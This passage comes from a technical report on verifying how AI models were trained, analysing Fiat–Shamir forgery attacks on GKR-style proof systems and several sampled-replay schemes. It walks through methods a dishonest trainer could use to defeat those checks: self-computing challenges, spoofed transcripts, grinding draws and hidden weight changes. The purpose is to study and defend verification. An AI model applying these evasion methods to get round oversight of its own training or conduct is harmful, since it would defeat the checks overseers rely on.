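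The first such example grew out of a planned bounty. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) reports that in late 2024 the Ethereum Foundation wanted to reward anyone who broke a Fiat–Shamir proof that used the popular hash function Poseidon. It asked Ron Rothblum, who had long been trying to attack a real-world protocol, to review the announcement. He objected that the contrived counterexamples, which the foundation's cryptographers did not know about, would qualify under its wording. Rothblum then began working with two of the cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, and Soukhanov suggested a target that people actually use.

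### Checking a whole program at random points

The target was a proof system based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It treats a program as an arithmetic circuit with layers of additions and multiplications, where each layer works on the results of the layer below. The prover claims that the circuit $C$, given a public input $x$ and a secret input $w$ (the witness), outputs $y$. In a proof of training, $w$ might be the data and the weights, and $y$ might be 1, meaning that every step followed the rules.

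Like the encoded proofs described earlier, the protocol turns lists of numbers into polynomials, so that different lists give polynomials that differ almost everywhere. For example, suppose a circuit working modulo 101 outputs 12 and 30, but the prover claims 12 and 31. The line with the value 12 at position 0 and 30 at position 1 is $12+18X$, while the false list gives $12+19X$. These lines meet only at $X=0$, so a check at a random one of the 101 positions misses the false claim with probability 1/101. Real systems have around $2^{128}$ positions. A longer list gives a polynomial in several variables, called its multilinear extension, which takes the listed values when every variable is 0 or 1.

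The verifier hasn't run the circuit, so it doesn't know the true line. It evaluates the claimed line at a random point $r$ and then has to find out whether the true one has the same value there. Write $\hat V_0$ for the polynomial of the output layer and $\hat V_1$ for that of the layer below. Each output adds or multiplies two values from below, so

$$\hat V_0(r)=\sum_{a,b}\Big[\mathrm{add}(r,a,b)\big(\hat V_1(a)+\hat V_1(b)\big)+\mathrm{mul}(r,a,b)\,\hat V_1(a)\,\hat V_1(b)\Big]$$

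where $a$ and $b$ run over the positions in the lower layer, and "add" and "mul" are polynomials that describe the wiring.

Adding all this up would take the verifier as long as computing the layer, so the two sides use the sum-check protocol. The prover sums over every variable except one and sends the result as a polynomial in that variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, replaces the variable with a random number, and moves on to the next variable. This leaves a claim about $\hat V_1$ at random points, which the two sides merge into a claim about one point. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the inputs. The verifier can evaluate the public input's polynomial itself. For the witness, it relies on a polynomial commitment, which lets the prover prove the value of a committed polynomial at one point.

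A false output therefore becomes a false claim about the inputs, unless one of the random points happens to be bad. The prover also commits only to the witness, so for one training step of a large model, it would not have to commit to a huge number of intermediate values.

In the Fiat–Shamir version, the point for the output layer is

$$r=h(\langle C\rangle,\,x,\,y,\,\alpha)$$

where $\langle C\rangle$ is a digest (a short fingerprint) of the circuit and $\alpha$ is the commitment to the witness. The hash covers the whole statement and everything the prover has sent, so this is the strong form of the transform.

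### A program that computes its own challenge

Suppose the circuit outputs $(\gamma,\gamma-1)$ but the prover claims $(0,0)$. The true line is $\gamma-X$, and the claimed line is zero everywhere. They agree only at $X=\gamma$, so the false claim passes if the $\gamma$ that the circuit outputs is the challenge.

A cheating prover can't do this simply by computing the challenge and then writing it into the program or its inputs. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, every such change alters the hash input and therefore the challenge, so the prover has to start again. Grinding doesn't help either. In Green's example, only one of $2^{256}$ challenges is weak, and a prover that tries $2^{50}$ hashes finds it with probability $2^{-206}$.

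But the circuit can compute the challenge itself while it runs. For that it needs its own digest, which nobody can write into it without changing the digest. Khovratovich and colleagues get around this by supplying the digest as the witness. Their circuit $C^*$ works as follows:

1. It reads its secret input $w$ as a digest.
2. It computes the commitment $\alpha$ to $w$, as the proof system would.
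3. It computes $\gamma=h(w,y^*,\alpha)$, where $y^*=(0,0)$.
4. It outputs $(\gamma,\gamma-1)$.

The two outputs always differ by one, so no witness can produce $(0,0)$. The prover claims that one does. It sets $w=\langle C^*\rangle$, commits to it, and derives the challenge as the rules demand. (The circuit has no public input, so $x$ drops out.)

$$r=h(\langle C^*\rangle,y^*,\alpha)=\gamma$$

Suppose the result is 37. The circuit then outputs 37 and 36, and its line $37-X$ is zero at the challenge point, 37. The claimed outputs also give zero there, so the remaining claim about the lower layers is true and the prover can complete the proof honestly.

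The forgery succeeds with certainty. In round-by-round soundness terms, the prover starts in a doomed state and the first challenge always moves it out of that state. The bound $Q\cdot\max_i\varepsilon_i$ doesn't rule this out, because it holds for a hash that behaves like a random oracle, and here the circuit contains the hash. The same circuit would be useless against a live verifier, because it can't compute a challenge the verifier hasn't drawn yet.

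### Two programs with the same outputs

A thief or a treaty violator has no use for a proof that a strange circuit outputs two zeros, so Khovratovich and colleagues extend the attack to useful programs. For any circuit $C$ and any false output $y^*$, they construct a circuit that gives the same output as $C$ on every input but lets the prover produce an accepted proof that the output is $y^*$.

The new circuit first computes the true output $y=C(x,w)$ and a number $\gamma$. It then passes four values through a small selector:

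$$S(a,b,c,d)=(a-b)(c-d)+d$$

With the inputs $(\gamma,\gamma-1,y,y^*)$, the difference $a-b$ is always 1, so the selector returns $y$. For example, when $y=0$ and $y^*=1$, it computes $1\cdot(0-1)+1=0$. If the first two inputs were both zero, the selector would return $y^*$ instead.

The cheating prover runs the proof for the selector as if its inputs had been $(0,0,y,y^*)$. For those values the claimed output is correct, so the selector's part of the proof goes through and leaves a claim about the four values at a random point $(z_1,z_2)$. At that point, the polynomials for the real and the pretended values differ by

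$$(\gamma-z_1)(1-z_2)$$

which vanishes if $\gamma=z_1$. So the circuit has to compute $z_1$ in advance. It can do this by simulating the selector's part of the proof, including the hashes. The pretended values don't contain $\gamma$, so the simulation doesn't need to know $\gamma$ already. The claim is then true of the real values as well, and the prover finishes honestly.

In the running example, suppose $C$ checks a training transcript and outputs 1 if every step followed the agreement and 0 otherwise. The altered program also outputs 0 for every run that broke the rules, so a rival would find no error however many transcripts it tested. Yet the state could present a proof that the program had output 1 without having a single valid training step. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore give the verifier completely different protection, and the rival can tell them apart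 only by inspecting their code.

### What the attack needs

For the attack to work, the prover has to supply the circuit, choosing it after seeing the hash function and the commitment scheme. Cryptographers call resistance to such attacks adaptive soundness. The circuit must also be deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment, so it needs at least as many layers as the two combined, plus a small constant. The witness only needs to be long enough to hold a digest, which takes two 128-bit numbers for a 256-bit digest.

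The prover's commitments also matter. In GKR, the prover doesn't commit to the intermediate results, so the circuit can compute the hash without any record of that computation going into $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ had to cover those results, the circuit would need a commitment to its own computation before finishing it.

Khovratovich and colleagues show that a verifier can approve a circuit in advance, check that it contains no hash function, and still be vulnerable, because some circuits run other programs. One of their example circuits simulates a general-purpose computer for a fixed number of steps and takes the program as part of the witness. The prover supplies a program that reproduces its own code (a quine), computes the commitment and the hash, and returns $\gamma$. The attack works against any efficient hash function and commitment, but the circuit must be very deep, and it still ends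 by outputting $\gamma$ and $\gamma-1$.

Another example is a circuit that evaluates smaller circuits. It is less demanding, but it requires the commitment to a whole witness to be the sum of the commitments to its parts, as in many schemes based on elliptic curves or lattices. The commitment to the smaller circuit takes the place of the digest. The researchers couldn't apply this directly to the hash-based commitments that STARKs use, but many such systems put different polynomials under separate Merkle roots, which makes them vulnerable.

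### How worried should a verifier be?

Khovratovich and colleagues call their result very concerning, although they know of no attack on protocols that lack the properties just described. Shortly before publishing, they warned Polyhedra, which sold a version of the vulnerable system as Expander. Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on the researchers' suggested change.

Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), finds the paper exciting as theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical breaks. He considers the vulnerable situations only slightly less weird than those in earlier papers. He thinks the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible, but older counterexamples had already ruled out a proof that covers every protocol. The new one also removes the hope of a proof that covers every protocol in ordinary use. In a talk at the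 Real World Crypto Symposium, Ciobotaru, Peter and colleagues (2025) classed the attack as theoretical with practical implications, and separately listed faulty implementations as a danger already encountered in practice.

The experts whom Quanta Magazine interviewed disagreed about the practical risk. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University worried more about bugs in the near term, because including the malicious circuit makes a program less efficient and therefore unlikely to be used in a real application. Canetti was more concerned about the attack, because programmers constantly adapt code to new systems, and an attacker might slip the extra circuit into complex code unnoticed. Eylon Yogev thought that someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

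Later events support Thaler's worry about bugs. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found six systems, including Expander, that didn't always put the public claim into the hash before drawing challenges, which is the ordinary mistake behind Frozen Heart.

His efficiency argument, however, assumes that someone other than the attacker chooses among competing programs. A state that proves its own training run writes the program itself. A few extra hashes and a commitment would add almost nothing to the run's computation, so the overhead wouldn't reveal the attack.

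### Making the challenge too hard to compute

As a countermeasure, Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping the circuit too simple to compute the hash. A designer can make the hash deeper, for instance by applying it many times, or make the circuit shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate results. They leave open whether this is secure. Arnon and Yogev consider it impractical. Designers make hash functions fast and circuits large, and the verifier has to compute the hash too. If the hash were harder to compute than the circuit, checking the proof would save the verifier no work compared with running the program.

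Arnon and Yogev propose to put a puzzle in between that takes long to solve but little time to check:

$$z=h(\text{statement and messages}),\qquad s=\mathrm{Solve}(z),\qquad r=h(\text{statement and messages},\,s)$$

The prover sends the solution $s$ along with the proof. Solving the puzzle must take more work than the whole circuit performs, so the circuit can't compute $s$. The prover can't supply $s$ to the circuit either, because the puzzle depends on the circuit's digest and the committed witness, so adding $s$ to the circuit or the witness would change the puzzle.

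The proof-of-work puzzles described earlier, which ask for a hash with enough leading zeros, are unsuitable here. A circuit can contain a fixed guess at the solution, which is right once in a million times if the puzzle demands 20 zero bits. The prover could then vary the circuit about a million times until the guess fits. Arnon and Yogev need a puzzle that nobody can solve by luck, so they use a large Merkle tree. The solver fills about $\ell/2$ leaves with values derived from $z$, computes the root, and lets a hash of the root pick $\lambda$ leaves to open. An attacker may prepare with $t_1$ hashes before seeing the puzzle and then compute up to $t_2\le\ell/4$ more. Its chance of success is at most

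$$\frac{t_1+t_2+1}{2^{\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda=128$ and $2^{95}$ hashes of preparation, this is about $2^{-33}$, or one in nine billion, as long as $t_2$ is much smaller.

For a proof of a full training run, such a puzzle would take enormous work, because solving it has to take longer than running the training program. The trainer probably wouldn't notice much difference, since a cryptographic proof of the run would already take many times more computation than the run itself.

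The security proof covers three-message protocols in an idealised model where the circuit can query the random oracle directly. Ordinary Fiat–Shamir already fails in that model, so the model captures the trick behind the published attack. The proof doesn't cover GKR itself, which has many rounds and needs a circuit with a short description, which a circuit containing a random oracle lacks. For GKR, Arnon and Yogev can say only that the published attack no longer works and that a new one would have to exploit some other feature of the protocol. Their change also doesn't stop the 2019 attack on Kilian's protocol or protect one version of Barak's protocol.

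### From circuits to source code

In August 2026, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack beyond GKR to systems in which a program generates the statement. The prover submits code, and a compiler turns it into a list of equations that a valid run must satisfy, often in a format called R1CS. If the conversion is expressive enough, and the challenges depend on the code instead of the equations, a prover that controls the code can prove false statements. Fenzi shows that variants of two proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable.

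These systems normally make the prover commit to a value for every variable in the equations, including intermediate results. So a commitment to the whole computation, which GKR lacks, doesn't seem to be enough protection when the program also generates the statement.

Fenzi's remedy is to derive the first challenge from the generated equations. He proves that this makes the system as secure as the same protocol for equations that no program generated. A designer of training proofs should therefore add the compiled program to the values that the hash must cover. This doesn't stop the attack on GKR, though, because the challenge there already depends on a digest of the circuit.

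*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) gives a computer-assisted proof that a GKR-based system is sound, but only for random challenges. It lists the Fiat–Shamir step and the 2025 attack under its limitations.

### Proofs that need no random oracle

For some protocols, cryptographers can prove Fiat–Shamir secure with a real hash function. *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?*, by Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, contrasts this with the usual approach of assuming a random oracle. These security proofs rely on one property of the hash, generally some form of correlation intractability, which means that nobody can find an input that has a specified bad relation to its own hash. An example of such an input is a false proof whose hash is a challenge it can answer.

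No fixed hash function can avoid every relation, because every input satisfies the relation "the output is the hash of the input." The 2004 counterexamples are based on this idea. Researchers therefore look for protocols whose bad challenges follow a simple enough rule, and then construct a hash function that avoids those challenges.

The original GKR protocol is among the successes. Kalai (2024), in *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments (SNARGs) for NP*, removes its interaction for low-depth computations. The attack doesn't contradict this, because it needs a circuit deep enough to compute the hash and targets a version of GKR with a committed witness. The positive result fits a training run poorly, because each of the run's 100,000 steps depends on the one before, which makes the computation very deep, and because the trainer usually wants to hide the data. Arnon and Yogev add that such constructions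 are often inefficient and have limited practical use so far.

### What carries over to proofs of training

The conditions of the attack on GKR apply to training as follows:

| The attack needs | In a GKR-style proof of training | In a plain spot check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that the prover chooses | Present if the trainer supplies the code | Often present |
| A program that can compute the hash and the commitment | Probably present for a single training step, certainly in a recursive proof | Possible |
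| Intermediate results that the prover doesn't commit to | Depends on the design | Absent, since the root covers every record |
| A check that compares polynomials at a random point | Present | Absent, since the verifier repeats the steps |

The running example, in which a hash selects 500 recorded steps, is safe from this attack. The attack would require some training step to compute the challenge, which depends on the root $R$, but $R$ depends on the record of that same step. Even if a program could compute the challenge, a false step would still fail when the verifier repeated it. The best strategy known for the prover is still grinding.

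In cryptographic proofs of training, the risk depends mostly on who controls the code. A developer may regard its training program as a trade secret and give the verifier only a fingerprint of it. The verifier can't inspect the program for a hidden hash function, and comparing outputs wouldn't reveal one. If the agreement prescribes the program and the verifier compiles it, the main attack fails. The attack may work again if the prescribed program is an interpreter that runs whatever code the trainer supplies.

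Restricting the trainer to neural networks wouldn't fully solve the problem. Ordinary activation functions can imitate logic gates, so in principle someone could build a hash function out of network layers. Such a network would look very odd, and a verifier that could read the architecture would have good reason to question it.

The order of the commitments also matters. In the published attack, the witness is the program's own digest. If the trainer had to commit to its transcript before anyone fixed the program, the witness couldn't contain that digest. An attacker might put the digest in a free field of the public input instead, but it would then be publicly visible.

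*VRMaaS*, the system for reward models, builds its proofs from sum-checks, as GKR does. It commits to its tensors (arrays of numbers) as well as its weights before it draws its challenges, which makes it a less obvious target than a circuit where only the witness is committed. Its security argument models its hash function, Poseidon2, as a random oracle and bounds the loss by $Q/2^{\kappa}$ for $Q$ queries and a $\kappa$-bit output. With 256 bits and $2^{95}$ queries, the bound would be $2^{-161}$. It applies only to searching for lucky hashes, which a prover with a malicious circuit doesn't need to do.

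Recursive proofs are harder to defend. A system that can't prove 100,000 steps at once may prove them one at a time, with each proof also confirming that the previous one was valid. This requires recomputing the previous proof's challenges, so the program being proved must contain the hash function. Banning programs that can compute the hash would therefore rule out recursion. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft standard, recommends its method for recursion because the hash takes little work inside a circuit. That would also make the hash easier to fit into a malicious circuit.

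The random oracle model offers no general justification for recursive proofs. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites a proof that in this model no system can give short proofs for every computation that queries the oracle. The known ways around this give the oracle extra features that an ordinary hash function lacks, such as a signature on each answer. This doesn't make recursive proofs forgeable. Besides using the hash function, the attack requires the program to feed the predicted challenge into its own output or selector, which a verifier can exclude by fixing the entire recursive program.

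Khovratovich and colleagues and Fenzi attacked general-purpose proof systems. Neither attack was on a proof of training.

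## How do proposed proofs of training choose what gets checked?

Proposed proofs of training either cover every step or rely on replaying a sample of steps. A full proof leaves the prover no selection to influence. Its random challenges only decide at which points the verifier tests the prover's equations, and a false claim passes those tests so rarely that retrying is pointless. In sampled replay, someone repeats a few of the recorded steps, chosen by a random draw or a fixed rule. A single draw may well miss every false step, so the protection depends on whether the prover can predict or repeat the draw.

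### Proving every step

A training step consists of a forward pass that computes the model's predictions, a backward pass that works out how each weight should change, and an update that applies those changes. In a full proof, the prover writes all this arithmetic as equations and proves them with methods such as the sum-check protocol, which almost certainly exposes even one wrong multiplication.

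*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) calculates the error for a proof system of this type, but applies the system to a finished model rather than its training. Each sum-check accepts a false claim with probability at most $2^{-248}$. The weakest component is a lookup in a table of precomputed function values, with an error of about $2^{-220}$. If a hash supplied the random points, the bound $Q\cdot\max_i\varepsilon_i$ would limit a prover with $2^{95}$ attempts to a chance of about $2^{-125}$ against that component. By contrast, when 1% of the steps are false and a spot check covers 500 steps, one cheating attempt in 152 succeeds.

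The whole system has about 127 bits of security, less than these tests alone, because its commitments rely on a hard problem about elliptic curves. The calculation assumes that the prover hasn't built the hash function into the program, which is how the attack on GKR works.

The obstacle to full proofs is the computation they take. Kaizen, an early system for neural networks published by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues in 2024, proves complete training steps, including the backward pass. Liang and colleagues quote its reported times for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, as 882 seconds per step for proving and 130 milliseconds for verification. At that rate, one machine would take 2.8 years to prove the 100,000 steps of the running example, even though VGG-11 is thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

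Newer systems prove steps of fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small adapter attached to it. The table combines figures from Liang and colleagues with those that Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected for their survey:

| System | What one proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 s |
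| VeriLoRA (2026) | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | One LoRA step | Not reported | 17–31 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One evaluation of a finished model on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 s |

The hardware and security levels differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the steps they prove. If that ratio held for ordinary training, a data centre would need about 80 years to prove a month-long run. Extra machines would shorten the proving time, because the prover can work on many steps at once, but they wouldn't reduce the total computation.

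Much of the extra work comes from accounting for every intermediate value, which the prover does with large whole numbers that AI chips handle poorly. For one LoRA step of a model with 7 billion parameters, VeriLoRA allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The step fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang are more optimistic in their 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

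Even a complete proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one AI chips normally perform. Chips train with floating-point numbers and round after each operation, whereas these systems first convert the numbers to integers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that such a proof does not directly establish anything about the exact result. They designed a version of GKR in which both the prover and the verifier may calculate approximately, but this result is theoretical. With current systems, a developer who wants to prove a whole run has to train in the arithmetic that the proof supports. Otherwise, the calculation being proved will produce somewhat different weights.

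### Proving something about the finished model

zkLLMPoT avoids most of this work by proving nothing about the training steps. Its name refers to proofs of training, but what it certifies is how a committed model performs on a test. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier chooses what to measure, such as the model's average error on a text, and the range of results it will accept.
2. The prover fixes the program that computes this measure and commits to the model's weights.
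3. The verifier picks the test texts and sends them.
4. The prover runs the model on them, reports the result, and proves that the committed weights produce it.

The weights stay secret, and the proof does not depend on the length of the training run. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds and is done once per model. Each proof is 17 to 20 mebibytes, and the verifier checks it in under half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times in the table by adding up separate benchmarks run on artificial data of the right dimensions, so a complete proof of a real model could take longer.

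A rival state could use this certificate to look for signs of forbidden training. If the model predicts a particular piece of attack code unusually well, it was probably trained on that code. But the state that built the model could train it a little further before committing to its weights, until the usual test texts no longer revealed the forbidden training. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only how these weights performed on these texts.

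Liang and colleagues have the verifier choose the texts after the prover makes its commitment, so that the prover cannot fit its model to the test. Choosing the texts with a hash of the commitment instead would make grinding possible again, even though the algebra in the proof would be as strong as before. If the model passes only one in a hundred of the possible tests, the prover would need to try a hundred different commitments on average.

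It wouldn't have to compute each of them from the beginning. The commitment to a row of weights $M_1,\dots,M_n$ has the form

$$C=M_1g_1+\dots+M_ng_n+\rho h$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and $h$ are fixed points on an elliptic curve and $\rho$ is a random number that hides the row. Raising $\rho$ by 1 adds $h$ to $C$, so a single addition gives a new commitment to the same weights and therefore a new test.

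### Replaying the largest updates

Sampled replay repeats some of the training itself, which avoids the computation that cryptographic proofs require. In Proof-of-Learning, the 2021 scheme that Shavit's transcript test builds on, the verifier repeats only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch, where an update is the change in the weights from one checkpoint to the next. Jia and colleagues expected false transcripts to contain unusually large updates, as a transcript with the single pasted jump described earlier would.

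The prover, however, decides how large its updates are. In Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, some of the scheme's own inventors showed how to direct the verifier to harmless updates. A state that wants to pass off a model trained on forbidden code would proceed like this:

1. It draws a straight line from the declared initial weights to the forbidden model's weights and places one checkpoint on it for each epoch.
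2. At the start of each epoch, it does a little honest training with a very high learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step). This produces $Q$ large updates, all of them valid.
3. It fills the rest of the epoch with invented checkpoints that lead to the next point on the line in smaller moves.

The verifier sorts the updates by size and repeats the largest, which the forger computed honestly, so it finds nothing wrong. Fang and colleagues tried this attack with $Q=5$ on two image classifiers trained for 200 epochs, and it misled the verifier every time. In an epoch of 391 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps, the five honest updates take 50 steps, so the forger does about an eighth of the real training.

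This attack needs no grinding because the rule contains no randomness. The prover knows what the verifier will check while it is still writing the transcript, so its first attempt succeeds. The only safeguard is a $Q$ larger than the prover expects. Fang and colleagues trace the weakness to an unproven assumption that if certain updates are valid, all the others are too. Nobody knows how to find such a set of updates without checking all of them. A random sample can't guarantee that the remaining updates are valid either, but it limits how many false steps are likely to go unnoticed.

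A second attack worked even when the verifier repeated every update. The forger again invents checkpoints along a line, but places them so close together that each move is smaller than the verifier's tolerance for hardware noise, and declares a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier repeats an update, the weights barely move. The recorded move is also tiny, so the two results agree within the tolerance. Making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update stopped all the attacks known at the time, though the researchers couldn't prove that this was the best possible rule.

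### A draw after every step

*Training Witnesses*, the September 2026 system by Liu and Sharma, decides about each step separately while the training is going on. The software adds an entry to a chain of records at each step, in this order:

1. Before the step, it records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the batch of data.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and averages.
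3. It hashes these entries, as described earlier, and about one time in a hundred the result selects the step for replay. The software then restores the earlier state, runs the declared training program on the recorded batch and compares the results.

The prover commits to the outcome of a step before anyone knows whether the software will replay it. The first record fixes the initial weights and the training program. The software measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain a whole data set and train on text that appears in no record.

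A program on the prover's own machine, the attestor, runs the replays and signs the results. The verifier repeats no training and only checks the signatures, the links between records and the reported comparisons, which one processor core can do. Readers without AI hardware can therefore check the certificate, but they have to trust the attestor.

In the running example, a rival with a collection of attack code could search the certificate for matches, because it includes a fingerprint of every short run of consecutive words in the training data. The replays connect these fingerprints to the actual training, since a state that recorded harmless text and trained on something else would fail any replay of that step.

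Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest model on two processors took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In tests with the smallest model, the replays detected added, removed and exchanged training data about as often as the theory predicts. Those attacks were spread evenly over the run, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the replays would detect a prover that puts all its cheating into a few steps.

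### Changes that the fingerprint misses

To save time, the software hashes a limited number of weighted sums from each row of a weight matrix after each step, rather than all the weights. Some changes to the weights cancel out in the sums. With a plain total, for example, a prover could raise one weight by 1 and lower another by 1 without changing the result. Because the sums use random factors, a change that leaves $l$ of them unchanged has to involve at least $l+1$ weights in the same row.

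During a replay, the attestor compares the sums and the optimizer's averages, along with one weight chosen at random. A change that cancels out in the sums and leaves the averages alone is therefore detected only if the random choice falls on an altered weight. Liu and Sharma's bound for one false step is

$$\Pr[\text{undetected}]\le 1-p\cdot\frac{G}{W}$$

plus a negligible term, where $p$ is the 1% replay rate, $G$ is the smallest number of altered weights that could escape the sums, and $W$ is the number of weights in the model.

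This guarantee can be very weak. If a model has a billion weights in rows of 2,048 and the software computes 21 sums per row, a hidden change could be as small as 22 weights. The bound then guarantees a detection probability of only $0.01\cdot22/10^9$, or about one in 4.5 billion. A change to 22 weights probably couldn't teach a model anything useful. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise hidden changes in a model with 100 million parameters and couldn't alter its behaviour on chosen texts without damaging it elsewhere or triggering the fingerprint check. That is encouraging, but they tested only one small model and their own method of attack. The figure of 1% per false step is therefore an estimate for ordinary cheating, and the detection probability they can prove for the worst case is much lower.

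### Would evasion take a hundred training runs?

If each false step has a 1% chance of detection, Liu and Sharma's estimate of 100 full training runs is right only for a run with about 458 false steps, as calculated earlier. With the 1,000 false steps of the running example, a prover would need about 23,000 runs on average to pass. A prover who inserted a forbidden model in a single false step would pass on the first attempt 99% of the time.

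All these figures assume that a bad draw forces the prover to restart the whole run. If the prover could redo single records instead, the design would be very easy to grind, because every step has its own draw, an extreme case of the split samples discussed earlier. The prover would redo a false step's record only if the hash selected it, which has a 1% chance on each draw. To hide 1,000 false steps, it would create about 1,010 records for them instead of repeating the run 23,000 times.

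Counting the replays wouldn't reveal the false steps. An honest run of 100,000 steps averages 1,000 replays, with a standard deviation of about 31. A run whose 1,000 false steps all avoided replay would average 990.

The attestor's changing secret prevents these repeated draws. The attestor derives each new secret from the old one with another hash. Someone who steals the current secret can calculate all the later ones but not the earlier ones, which would require reversing the hash. The keys that sign the records come from the same sequence, so a prover with the secret could also sign invented replay results and wouldn't need to search for favourable draws.

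This protection assumes that the prover can't extract the secret from the attestor's obfuscated code. Even without the secret, a prover might be able to save a copy of the program's memory before a draw and restore it if the result was unfavorable, unless the program could detect the restoration.

Liu and Sharma asked Kimi K3, an AI model, to reverse-engineer the software and produce a convincing false certificate. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They don't claim this was a thorough test, and a state could assign specialists to the problem for months.

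The mathematical analysis also allows a different attestor, based on a zkVM, which is software that produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. This would stop the prover from inventing replay results. But a zkVM normally hides nothing from the machine that runs it. If the prover owns that machine, it can read the secret, test records privately and give the zkVM only the ones it likes. The analysis treats the freshness of every draw as an axiom and doesn't show how to enforce it.

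### Drawing the sample after the record is sealed

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler order for LoRA fine-tuning. The prover records every step and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. After the run, it seals the whole transcript with a Merkle root and a hash chain. The verifier draws its sample only after the transcript is sealed, so the prover needs no secret program during training. The design takes the randomness from a public beacon, while the prototype uses local random numbers generated after sealing.

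To check a step, the verifier loads the last checkpoint before it and repeats everything from there, so it can catch a false step that isn't in the sample. Suppose there are 200 steps, a checkpoint after every ten, and one false step immediately after a checkpoint. The verifier repeats the false step if it samples any of the ten steps between that checkpoint and the next, so a random sample of ten steps exposes it with a probability of 41%. A prover that knows the schedule would instead make the last step before a checkpoint the false one, because the verifier repeats that step only if it samples it directly, which has a probability of 5%.

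In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the prover reports the model's error and the size of the update at each step, and the verifier ranks the steps by how unusual these figures look. The verifier takes part of its sample from the most unusual steps and the rest at random from the remaining ones. The ranking resembles the rule in Proof-of-Learning, but the random part gives every false step some chance of being checked, as long as the sample is large enough to include a randomly chosen step.

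How much the ranking helps depends on where the false steps end up. The table shows the chance that ten checks include at least one of five false steps among 200. For the ranked samples, it assumes that the verifier takes five checks from the 20 most unusual steps:

| Sample | Chance of selecting a false step |
|---|---|
| All ten checks drawn equally from the whole run | 22.8% |
| Ranked, with three false steps among the 20 most unusual | 65.0% |
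| Ranked, with no false step among the 20 most unusual | 12.3% |

A prover that can make its false steps look ordinary is therefore less likely to be caught by the ranked sample than by a plain one. False steps can also look ordinary without any effort by the prover. When Xia and colleagues inserted violations into training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the unusual group contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

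In timed audits of a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, the ranking shortened the audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate violation, and lengthened it by 38% for skipped updates that didn't look unusual. Each sample size was chosen to give at least a 90% chance of selecting a violation, using knowledge of where the violations were, which a real verifier wouldn't have. Against a state that knows the ranking rule, the plain sample seems safer.

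ReplayAudit has an advantage over Proof-of-Learning because it compares results exactly, so a forger can't hide small fabricated updates within an error tolerance. Its software makes the calculations exactly repeatable, and in separate tests it reproduced 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters bit for bit. However, the verifier sees the data and model states that it replays. This may be acceptable when a company checks a contractor that fine-tunes its model, but a state would be unlikely to show such information to a rival without something like the neutral cluster in Shavit's proposal.

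### Runs and histories that the checks don't reach

None of these designs can show what else the prover's computers did. A state could train two models, one on permitted data and one on attack code, and submit a transcript only for the first. A full proof of that transcript would be valid, and a check of any sample of it would pass. To find the second run, a verifier needs information from outside the transcript, such as the chip records that Shavit proposes.

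A prover can also prepare a false history before it commits. If that history contains a single pasted jump, as in the running example, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. A full proof would expose the jump, so the prover would need a history in which every step is valid.

The state could start the recorded history late. It would train on forbidden code in secret, declare the result as its initial weights, and record an honest run from there. Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the initial weights but make no claim about what those weights contain, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning as well. An agreement could require the run to start from random weights generated by a prescribed method, but the state could still use its secret model to write harmless-looking training texts that pass on some of what the model learned. Every step would recompute correctly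 from the declared data. Xia and colleagues do not try to detect harmful data that the prover has committed to.

The prover might also look for valid steps that lead exactly to the forbidden weights. Ordinary retraining won't reach them. When Fang and colleagues trained the same small image classifier several times, changing only the random choices, the finished models were on average 71 units apart, although each was only about 55 units from the point where all weights are zero. They found no efficient way to construct a fully valid history for a given model. They also couldn't prove that none exists, and they consider this an open problem in the theory of how neural networks learn.

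## What removes the prover's freedom to search?

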